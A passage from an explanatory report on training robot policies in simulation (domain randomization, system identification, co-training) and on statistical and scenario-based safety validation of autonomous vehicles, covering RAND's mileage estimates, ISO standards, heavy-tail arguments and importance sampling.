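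| Training and type of policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with memory | 91% | 89% (28 trials) |
| Randomized, shown the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% (20 trials) |
| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 67% (12 trials) |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0% (10 trials) |

For policies without memory, randomization raised the real-world success rate from 0% to 67%. Adding memory seems to have raised it further, but there were too few trials to show by how much.

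The team also trained policies with memory, each without one kind of variation. Success on the real robot fell to 29% when training kept the time between actions constant and to 25% when it left out sensor noise, but only to 64% when it fixed the masses of the arm's parts. An engineer who focused on weight and friction might have omitted timing variation and sensor noise, the two most important of these. The researchers also attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, and the fully randomized policy still succeeded 91% of the time. The simulator did not model the packet, but the packet's main effect was to reduce friction, which training had varied widely.

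### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI tried the method on a much harder task. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm to a series of requested orientations. Their simulator was a rough approximation. It applied forces directly to the joints, although tendons move the real fingers, and treated the contact between finger and block as rigid.

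The researchers varied the block's size by 5% either way, friction by 30%, and the masses of the block and the hand's parts by 50%. Joint damping ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its calibrated value. They also added effects that the physics engine lacked, including delayed actions, slack in the motors, tracking markers that briefly froze, and small random forces on the block. They withheld the hand's touch sensor readings from the policy because they could not simulate them well.

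The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task without randomization and about 100 years to reach the same performance with full randomization. The team ran many simulations in parallel, so the 100 years of experience took about 50 hours to run.

A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds on one rotation, or completed 50 rotations in a row. The median was 50 rotations in simulation but 13 on the real hand, where ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. Without any randomization, the median on the real hand was 0. It was 2 when the team left out only the physics randomization. It was also 2 when they left out only the added effects, so varying the simulator's existing parameters was not enough.

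Some failures occurred when the edge of the block caught in one of the hand's screw holes, which the team had not modelled in the simulator. With a sphere, the hand completed only a few rotations in a row. The researchers suggested that this was because they had not randomized any parameters for rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to small imperfections such as the screw holes.

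Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, moved on to a puzzle with its own moving parts. Existing software worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. Setting the ranges by hand had taken months of trial and error in the earlier project, so the team automated it:

1. Training begins in a single simulator, calibrated to the real hand.
2. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others as usual, and records how well the policy does.
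3. If the average result is above an upper threshold, the program widens the range at that edge by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, the program narrows the range.

By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. The team kept improving the simulator and the policy for several months, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

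Scrambling or solving the cube took 43 successful steps in a row: 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed the full sequence in 2 of 10 real trials and at least half of it in 6. In those trials, sensors inside the cube measured the positions of its faces. When the system used cameras for this as well, it never completed the sequence and got halfway twice. A policy trained with the ranges from 2018 completed a median of 2 steps and never got halfway.

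Randomization was also essential for the vision network. A network trained without it estimated the cube's orientation to within 4° on simulated images, compared with 6.5° for one trained with it. On real images, the network trained without randomization had an error of 129°, compared with 7.8° for the other.

### Policies that work out which simulator they are in

The parameters stay the same during most of an episode, so a policy can learn about them from its early observations. Both OpenAI policies were recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier observations. In 2018, a policy without memory reached a median of 3.5 rotations on the real hand, compared with 13 for a policy with memory, though the team measured the two at different times.

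In the 2019 project, researchers examined this memory more closely in 10,000 simulated trials of flipping the cube. The first flip took longest, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds, some 1.6 seconds faster. When they erased the memory partway through a trial, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. When they changed the physics and left the memory intact, flips slowed in the same way, but the policy also failed more often, probably because it had chosen actions that suited the old physics.

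Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. It did little better than chance at the start of a trial but was soon right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, it was right only 50% to 60% of the time, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand moves the cube slowly. These results are good evidence that the policy infers some of the physics of its environment, but they come from simulation. On the real hand, the researchers noted only that drops seemed more common early in a trial, and did not count them.

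Suppose again that µ ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 in training, and that the braking car can detect the obstacle from far away. A policy that cannot estimate µ must allow 27.4 m to stop on every road, because µ could be as low as 0.5. A policy that brakes lightly beforehand and stores how much the car slowed needs only 17.2 m on a road with µ = 0.9.

Neither policy has trained on ice, where µ might be 0.15 and the car needs about 81 m to stop. The policy with the fixed margin would hit the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h). The other policy might detect the poor grip and brake even earlier than it did in training, but it was never rewarded for doing so and could equally treat the ice like the most slippery road it had trained on.

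### What the theory assumes

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved limits on how badly a policy trained this way can do. They treat the randomized simulator as a family of simulators and assume that one member, M*, behaves exactly like the real world, though nobody knows which. They also assume that training finds the best possible policy for the average over the family. They define the gap as

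Gap(π) = V*(M*) − V^π(M*)

where V* is the best total reward that any policy could earn in the real world and V^π is what the trained policy earns. For a family of M simulators and a task of H steps, they prove that

Gap = O( D √(M³ H log(MH)) )

O(…) means "at most a constant times". D, the diameter, is an upper limit on the average number of steps the quickest route takes from any state to any other. The total loss grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer. The policy needs memory to achieve this, because it has to adjust to the simulator it is in.

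Part of the proof goes as follows. Suppose some policy loses at most C in every simulator of the family, compared with the best policy for that simulator. The trained policy has the lowest average loss, so that average is also at most C, and its losses across all M simulators add up to at most M × C. No loss can be negative, so the loss in any single simulator, including M*, is at most M × C. The argument does not apply if the real world is outside the family, as the icy road is.

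Chen and colleagues' result also depends on the limit on D. They prove that without it, the gap can grow in proportion to H, which is as fast as it can grow for any policy. This result therefore suits the robot arm, which can return to any earlier position, better than the braking car, which cannot undo a crash.

Continuous parameter ranges contain infinitely many simulators, so the limit on the gap depends on the probability that a random draw lands close to reality. The lower that probability, the weaker the limit. If a draw has an even chance of being close on each of ten independent parameters, it will be close on all ten only about once in 1,000 draws. Widening the ranges makes them more likely to include the real world but also makes draws near it rarer. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticises uniform randomization for ignoring available data from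 the real system, and studies a method that first fits the distribution of simulator parameters to such data.

### Using data from the real robot

System identification means measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator's parameters until the simulated robot behaves like the real one. OpenAI did this for the hand before randomizing, and the 2019 team reported that better calibration improved performance significantly. System identification works when the simulator has the right structure but the wrong parameter values. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes this case from one where the simulator lacks a mechanism.

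A good fit can hide a structural error. Suppose the real car has a delay of 0.6 s and a friction coefficient µ of 0.7, so that it stops from 15 m/s in 25.4 m, but the simulator has a fixed delay of 0.3 s. An engineer who can adjust only friction can match that distance by setting µ to 0.55. But at 8 m/s, the simulated car stops in 8.3 m and the real one in 9.5 m. The engineer would have to test at more than one speed to notice the error.

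To correct such errors, a residual model learns the difference between simulation and reality from data and adds it to the simulator's output. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used this method for Swift, an autonomous racing drone. They first trained its policy in an ordinary simulator for 50 minutes, then flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded its true position.

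The recording revealed two kinds of error. The drone's estimates of its own position and speed were wrong in a partly random way, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that generates plausible random errors. Its acceleration differed from the simulated one in a mostly repeatable way, so they modeled the difference by averaging the five most similar recorded moments. They added both models to the simulator and continued training there. They never randomized the drone's physics.

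Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest race time. In separate simulated tests, a policy trained with domain randomization could not finish a lap once Kaufmann and colleagues added realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics, while Swift's method could. They concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because only Swift had used real data. Given the same model of sensor errors, the other methods completed more of the track, but only Swift completed it reliably.

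The residual models describe one drone on one track. Swift's vision system depends on the track looking the same as it did during training, and a change in lighting can make it fail. Swift's policy also received no information about the opposing drone, and four of Swift's ten losses were collisions with the opponent.

In joint training, or co-training, developers leave the simulator as it is and train the policy on simulated and real examples together. *HyperSim* (2026) gives the usual formula for the error to minimise:

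L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

where L_sim and L_real are the policy's errors in imitating the simulated and real examples, and α is the chance of drawing a simulated one. With α = 1, the policy learns only from simulation. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) reports an average improvement of 37.9% over training on real data alone. In *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), adding about 1,500 simulated examples to 100 real ones raised a robot's success rate from 52% to 86%, mostly in conditions that the real examples did not cover. Matching the simulated scenes to the real world accounted for more of the gain than matching the simulated behaviour.

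The methods need different amounts of real data and combine well. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend first reducing the gap as far as possible, then training the policy to tolerate what remains. A developer can use system identification or residual models for the first step and randomization for the second. But measurements can only reveal errors in the conditions where they were taken, so fifty seconds of flight in a well-lit hall provide no information about wind.

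### Results from 2026

Walking robots are among the clearest successes of simulated training. Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators that run thousands of robots at once led to breakthroughs in walking over difficult terrain, first on four legs and more recently on two. *Push the Limit* (2026) trained a full-size humanoid to sprint and take sharp corners. During training, the simulator varied the ground and gave the robot a random shove every 5 to 10 seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction.

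Humanoids are less reliable at tasks that also involve handling objects. The robot in *SUGAR* (2026), trained only in simulation, succeeded in 6 to 9 of 10 real trials on each of six tasks, such as carrying a box and picking up a bottle. With only ten trials, 6 successes are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%. For each of two tasks, *HuGo* (2026) tested the three control programs with the highest simulated success, running each 15 times on a real humanoid. The best program for each task succeeded in 93.3% of trials on one and 66.7% on the other, close to the simulated rates. Some of the others did worse than in simulation, mainly because contact and the robot's accuracy in following commands differed from the simulation. Both projects used motion capture, so their results provide little evidence about how well robots that rely on cameras would perform.

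*AGILE* (2026) reports similar causes of failure during the development of five humanoid skills, including standing up and dancing. Its developers addressed them by using randomization and penalizing movements too aggressive for real motors. All five skills then worked on real robots, but the developers had no motion-capture system and judged success from demonstrations.

Simulated demonstrations can now be about as useful as real ones. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 simulated demonstrations completed 43.3% of its tasks, compared with 46.7% after 100 real demonstrations. With 800 simulated demonstrations that covered more starting positions, table locations and objects, it succeeded in 69% of trials in situations the real demonstrations had not covered. The robot trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 23%. The difference could come from the greater variety, the larger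 number of demonstrations, or both.

Which parameters to vary depends on the task. For camera-guided robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera's position and the table's height helped most, and varying everything together worked best. For a bicycle robot, *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found no clear benefit from randomizing the strength of the motors' response.

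Training on a wider range of object positions than the real test uses may help. *AffordSim* (2026) trained a robot to put a banana on a plate. In the real test, the objects were always inside a 10 cm window. The best model succeeded in 3 of 10 trials after training with the same window and in 5 of 10 after training with a 20 cm window. However, the training set for the wider window also had four times as many examples, which may explain the improvement instead.

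### Testing with the simulator used for training

Developers often test a policy on new random draws from the simulator that trained it, which can be misleading, as OpenAI's work with a robot hand shows. In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues tested several policies on the block task, and every simulated test used the randomization ranges that the 2018 team had set by hand.

| Policy | Average rotations in simulation | Average rotations on the real hand |
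|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 policy, tested in 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Same policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy trained with the 2018 ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy with automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New policy with automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The team trained the new policy with the 2018 ranges and tested it in simulation on the same distribution. It scored slightly higher there than the policy trained for the same time with automatic ranges, but did far worse on the real hand. By 2019 the team had changed both the hand and the simulator without readjusting the old ranges to match, and testing on new samples from those ranges could not reveal the problem.

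More draws would not have helped, because a million simulated roads with µ between 0.5 and 0.9 contain no ice, and no setting of the 2018 simulator's parameters produces a screw hole. A better search for failures within the same parameters has the same limit. *ROBOGATE* (2026), for example, looks for the boundary between success and failure over friction, mass and visual properties, the same kinds of parameters that developers randomize in training. This can find bad combinations that an average score hides, but not failures that depend on anything outside those parameters. The test may also use the same mistaken definition of success as the training. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture.

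Testers can avoid some of these shared errors by using a simulator that was not used in training. In 2018, the OpenAI team trained their vision network on images from one rendering program and tested it on images from another. Its average position error was 3.1 mm on images from the first program, 3.7 mm on images from the second, and 9.3 mm on real images, though part of the error on real images came from errors in measuring the block's true position.

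## How many miles or scenarios would be enough?

Developers can avoid the sim-to-real gap by testing a car on real roads and counting how often it kills someone. But deaths are so rare that the car must travel an enormous distance before the count is a useful measure of safety.

### Driving without a failure

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out the distance for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. The calculation treats each mile as a separate trial that ends in a death with probability F, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the car's rate is no higher than F needs a distance that a car with that rate would complete without a death only 5% of the time:

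(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05)/F = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The approximation works because ln(1 − F) is close to −F when F is small. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

At the human rate, 275 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths on average. A car twice as safe as a human driver would still have at least one death, and so fail this test, 78% of the time. After one death, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total to reach the same confidence.

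Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for more demanding questions and for less serious events.

| What the tester wants to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
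| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A developer can collect enough miles to study crashes, but a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate. A car might avoid minor collisions and still, on very rare occasions, drive into a lorry at full speed.

Robotaxi fleets have grown well beyond 100 cars since 2016. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in five months and 11 billion in about 17 years. But Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before releasing the cars to the public, and a fleet of that size would normally be in service already.

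The formula also assumes that every mile tests the same system. If a developer updates the software once a month, a fleet of 100 cars drives about 1.8 million miles with each version. If no one dies in those miles, the developer can conclude only that the death rate is below 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. The developer can count miles driven with earlier versions only by assuming that the new version is at least as safe.

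Even a repair weakens the earlier evidence, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault might make the program. Discarding all the old miles after an update seems wasteful, because most updates change little. To decide how many miles to keep, engineers would need a measure of how similar the two programs are, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing one.

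### Earlier results from aviation

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, with stricter targets. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation.

Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, judged by someone with no other evidence about it. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

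t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand failure-free hours, and even odds of a billion would take a billion hours of testing. An observer who tests for a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must more or less believe before testing that the system will run that long without failing.

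That belief might come from a good record with the same development method. If all ten earlier products built with it met their targets and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the next one will is 11/12, or 92%. This is far too low for a system that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini also examined mathematical proof and backup programs written by separate teams, and found that combining all these kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough.

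Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not feasibly measure the reliability such software needs. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

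They then asked whether a developer could save time by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

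A simulator can shorten the wait because it can run faster than real time and on many computers at once. In a later article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test environment is accurate and whether the program that judges the results is correct. A developer who simulates 275 million miles without a death has shown only that deaths are rare in the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

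### From miles to scenarios

Most miles are uneventful, so a tester can learn more per mile by choosing situations deliberately. German research projects such as PEGASUS developed this approach, called scenario-based testing, for automated driving. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defined three levels of detail for a scenario. In its example, a car follows a truck through a bend. The numbers below are illustrative.

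| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Words that experts can discuss | A car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve |
| Logical | A range for each parameter, optionally with probabilities and conditions | Lane width 3.5–3.75 m; curve radius 600–900 m; truck 20–80 m ahead |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Lane width 3.5 m; curve radius 700 m; truck 40 m ahead |

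Only a concrete scenario can run as a test, and it also needs a description of how the car should behave. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), one car manufacturer has derived logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system from a United Nations regulation.

Engineers can lose details when they turn a verbal description of operating conditions into numbers. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) identifies mismatches between the verbal and numerical versions of an operational design domain as a major source of gaps in specifications. For the braking car, an engineer might turn "rain" into a range of friction coefficients and forget the water on the camera lens. The tests could then cover the whole friction range without testing the camera in rain.

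ISO 34502, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), describes a scenario-based testing process and applies to limited-access highways. Engineers first define the relevant range of scenarios and look for risk factors, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. They then build test scenarios containing those factors, decide whether to run each one in a simulator or physically, and evaluate the results. A developer might have to show, for example, that the car prevents every accident that a model of a competent and careful human driver would prevent.

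Engineers can reuse much of this analysis for different cars because it starts from the road. It accounts for general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but not for the weaknesses of a particular machine-learning algorithm, which ISO 34502 leaves to a separate analysis of the system.

A related standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken. For example, a working camera may fail to detect a pedestrian in glare. The standard divides scenarios into four areas, illustrated here with the braking car.

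| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A dry road, on which the car stops in time | A wet road, on which engineers know it stops too late |
| **Unknown** | A road surface nobody thought of, on which it stops in time | A road surface nobody thought of, on which it does not |

The developer has to shrink both hazardous areas. For known scenarios, the developer can change the car or restrict where it drives, then test again. For unknown ones, ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the aim as showing that the car is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe scenarios. This is a statistical claim about events nobody has listed, so the developer again needs evidence about how often rare events happen.

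### Counting combinations

Even a single logical scenario can contain more concrete scenarios than anyone can run. Suppose it has 12 parameters and the tester picks five values for each. The number of combinations is

5¹² = 244,140,625

At one second per test, one computer would need nearly eight years, and 1,000 computers would need less than three days. With 20 parameters, the same 1,000 computers would need about 3,000 years.

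Testers can greatly reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of values rather than every full combination. Twelve parameters with five values each form 66 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,650 combinations to cover. One test covers 66 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary.

Covering every pair of values takes at least 25 tests, and with 12 parameters it takes more. In a set of only 25, each pair would appear exactly once, so no two tests could share more than one value. For each parameter, a given test would share its value with four others, and these would have to be different tests for each parameter. The 24 other tests are enough for only six parameters. Covering 12 parameters takes a few dozen tests, still a tiny fraction of the 244 million possible combinations.

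Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose the worst values in the braking car's list are a speed of 15.5 m/s, a delay of 0.4 s and a friction coefficient of 0.62, and the next worst are the original 15 m/s, 0.3 s and 0.7. If any two are at their worst and the third is at its original value, the car stops within 24.5 m, short of the obstacle at 25 m. If all three are at their worst, it needs almost 26 m and hits the obstacle. Nearly two million of the 244 million combinations include all three worst values, yet a pairwise set may contain none of them. Forty tests can cover at most 32% of all three-way combinations.

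Which five values are tested also matters. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that testers often expect a small change in a parameter to have a small effect. This is reasonable for stopping distance, since a car that stops in time at friction coefficients of 0.6 and 0.7 will also do so at 0.65. But an image classifier may recognise a pedestrian at two light levels and miss the same pedestrian at one in between, so passing both tests doesn't show that the values between them are safe.

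Testers can choose values according to how often they occur on real roads, but then dangerous combinations may rarely appear. They can instead favour dangerous combinations and correct the estimated failure rate afterwards, as in importance sampling. Neither approach establishes when they can stop testing. Menzel and colleagues note that the combinatorial methods they discuss generate tests systematically but don't provide a meaningful measure of coverage.

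### Situations missing from the list

Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that a developer has tested, and some regulators now require developers to cover a minimum set. But people choose which situations to include, and a test programme can cover the whole set without revealing what they left out.

Neurohr and colleagues explain why neither of the usual sources, experts and recorded driving, can produce a complete list. Experts can work systematically, but they cannot guarantee that they have thought of everything. Recordings help only if they contain the relevant events and the sensors and labels capture them. Even a complete list can become outdated as new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, or human drivers start behaving differently around automated cars.

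Researchers commonly train and test driving models on the same scenarios in the CARLA simulator. To test how the models handle unfamiliar situations, *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) adds 17 new classes of scenario, such as animals crossing the road and unfamiliar obstacles. It pairs each of 100 new routes with a familiar one that has the same location and traffic.

Across seven learned driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value on the new routes. SimLingo's fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. When vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle but still planned to drive at full speed. In another scenario, the road was blocked by a wall, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four best models scored zero there, after near-perfect scores on the matching routes.

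The researchers chose the new scenarios to be difficult, so the results don't show how often such failures would happen on real roads. They also don't claim that the results transfer directly to real cars. But the experiment shows that a driving system can score well on a familiar list of scenarios and still fail severely on scenarios just outside it. A hand-written program with full information about the simulated world, extended to handle the new scenarios, succeeded on 95.3% of them, so the routes were not impossible.

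### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer can estimate how often a fleet will meet new types of situation without knowing what they are. The method, Good–Turing estimation, comes from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁/N

where N is the number of events in the log and N₁ is the number of types seen once. To see why this works, imagine removing one event from the log at random and treating it as the next event. It would be new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the log, and N₁ of the N events meet that condition.

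Suppose engineers log 10,000 events and find 40 types that appear exactly once. Dividing 40 by 10,000 gives an estimate that about 0.4% of future events will be of a type missing from the log. A fleet that meets a million events a day would meet about 4,000 of these, though the number would fall as engineers added the new types to the log.

The estimate assumes that future events come from the same mixture as past ones, so a log from Phoenix is of little use for estimating what will happen in an Oslo winter. It also depends on how finely engineers divide events into types. If they put every animal in one category, the first kangaroo will not count as a new type. Most new events may be harmless, and the formula does not distinguish them from dangerous ones. It also cannot be used to determine whether the 4,000 events belong to one new type or to thousands.

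### The heavy-tail argument

The number of types of surprise on the road determines how much a developer gains from fixing each one. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that a developer who fixes failures as they appear in test drives may never make a car safe enough. His argument applies if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a great many types that are each very rare but together fairly common.

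Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In both, a car initially meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles, and engineers perfectly fix how it handles each type of surprise after that type first appears.

| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each type occurs | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| Types fixed after 100 million miles | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
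| Rate of surprises afterwards | Almost zero | 99% of the original rate |

With many types, the engineers do ten times as much repair work and the car is hardly safer. Halving the rate would take nearly 7 billion miles. A developer can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell whether there are many types or few. In a log of 100 surprises, almost every type would appear only once if there were many types, and almost none would if there were few.

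Data from older software suggest that such distributions do occur. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time. They also describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while its total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Programmers had found the frequent faults early, and each later repair improved the program less. Only driving data can show whether surprises on the road follow the same pattern.

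The usual reply is that the list doesn't have to be complete before release, because a company can monitor its cars and revise it. Neurohr and colleagues consider monitoring and updates unavoidable for this reason, and ISO 21448 has a section on activities during operation. Monitoring has an advantage over human experience because every car in the fleet can receive a correction after one of them meets a new problem. Near misses can also reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

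How well this works depends on how many types each correction covers. In the case with 10,000 types, a fleet driving a billion miles a year would meet nearly 1,000 new types in its first year and reduce the rate of surprises by only about 10%. If the types instead formed 100 groups, and a correction for one type also handled the other 99 in its group, the rate would fall by about 63% after just 100 million miles. Corrections may not carry over this widely, however. *Fail2Drive* found that driving models that had learned to avoid familiar obstacles often failed with unfamiliar ones.

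Koopman also wanted engineers to generalise from observed surprises to classes of unusual situations. For surprises that remain, he argued that a car must detect unfamiliar situations and respond safely, for example by slowing down or stopping. This would reduce the harm from situations missing from the list, but the detector would need testing too, on situations its designers had not used to build it.

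## How do simulators produce the rare situations that matter?

A developer who simulates ordinary traffic needs about as many miles as a real fleet to measure a death rate, which means 275 million miles even if nobody dies. Engineers therefore change the simulation so that dangerous situations come up more often. Corso and colleagues distinguish three aims for such tests: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A method that works for one of these aims may be useless for another.

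### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often a system fails by making dangerous events more common in the test and then giving each of them less weight. Let p(x) be the probability of a sequence of events x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. After n runs, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ f(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

where f(x_i) is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 if it does not. If the tester makes an event 10,000 times as common, each occurrence counts one ten-thousandth as much.

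Suppose another car cuts in closely on 1 of every 100,000 stretches of road, and the tester puts a close cut-in into 1 of every 10 runs. In 10,000 runs there are 1,000 cut-ins, and the car under test crashes in 200 of them. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, so the estimated crash rate is

200 × 0.0001 / 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶

or 2 crashes per million stretches. With plain sampling, the tester would need 100 million runs to see as many crashes. The random error is small too, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 2.3 per million.

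That interval assumes the road frequency of cut-ins is correct. If cut-ins are five times as common as assumed, the true crash rate is 10 per million, not 2. More runs will not reveal the mistake, because they only narrow the interval around 2 per million. A tester who learns the true frequency can correct the estimate by multiplying the weights by five, without repeating any runs. But the frequency has to come from road data, where close cut-ins are also rare. If engineers find 10 of them in a million recorded stretches, the 95% confidence interval for the frequency runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 100,000 stretches.

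The method can also mislead when a car crashes in ways that the tester did not make more common. Suppose the car also crashes on 3 of every million stretches for reasons unrelated to cut-ins, which makes the true rate 5 per million. There is a 97% chance that none of the test's 9,000 runs without a cut-in ends in a crash, in which case the estimate stays at about 2 per million. Otherwise, a single crash with a weight of 1.1 pushes it above 100 per million. The estimate is unbiased, because its average over many repetitions of the test would be 5 per million, but almost every individual test gives a figure that is too low.

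Even the average is right only if q(x) is above zero for every possible crash, because weighting cannot correct for crashes that the test can never generate.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In real traffic, many drivers make choices at every moment, so a tester cannot easily work out by hand which combinations of choices to make more common in simulation. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to select them.

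They first needed a traffic model to supply p. Drivers in the traffic simulator SUMO never crash by default, so the researchers replaced them with a model built from recordings of real drivers in two University of Michigan projects. At each 0.1-second step, the model gives the probability of every manoeuvre a car might make, such as changing lanes or braking by a certain amount.

The network changes this traffic very little. A separate calculation picks out the nearby car that could most easily cause a crash, along with its most dangerous manoeuvre. The network sets the probability of that manoeuvre, and all the other cars follow the traffic model. Feng and colleagues limited the changes because the weight of a run is the product of p/q over all its steps. If the test altered many cars at every step, the weights would differ enormously between runs, and a few crashes with large weights would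 dominate the estimate.

The network was hard to train because crashes are so rare that most of the data contain no useful information. The researchers removed every moment when the surrounding cars could hardly affect the chance of a crash, which explains the word "dense" in the title. In a preliminary experiment where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Without this filtering, the network made no progress.

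Feng and colleagues also found that a network trained on the traffic it was controlling produced a test that underestimated the crash rate. The training reward is higher when the estimates have less random variation, so a network can earn it by avoiding the crashes that are hardest to estimate. They therefore collected the training data with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% chance.

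The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
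| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The researchers checked the method on the two-lane highway by also running 234 million ordinary simulated tests. The weighted crash rates agreed with the ordinary ones, including the rates for separate types of crash. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold because the weights varied from crash to crash. If every crash had the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough instead of 91,000.

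On the two Michigan test tracks, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving system Autoware drove among virtual cars. The team used a simpler traffic model there because the full one would have required around 10,000 laps, so the much larger speed-ups do not mean that the method works better with a real car. The Lincoln received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the tests did not cover its ability to detect other cars with cameras or laser sensors. The experiments varied the road and the surrounding vehicles but left weather for future work.

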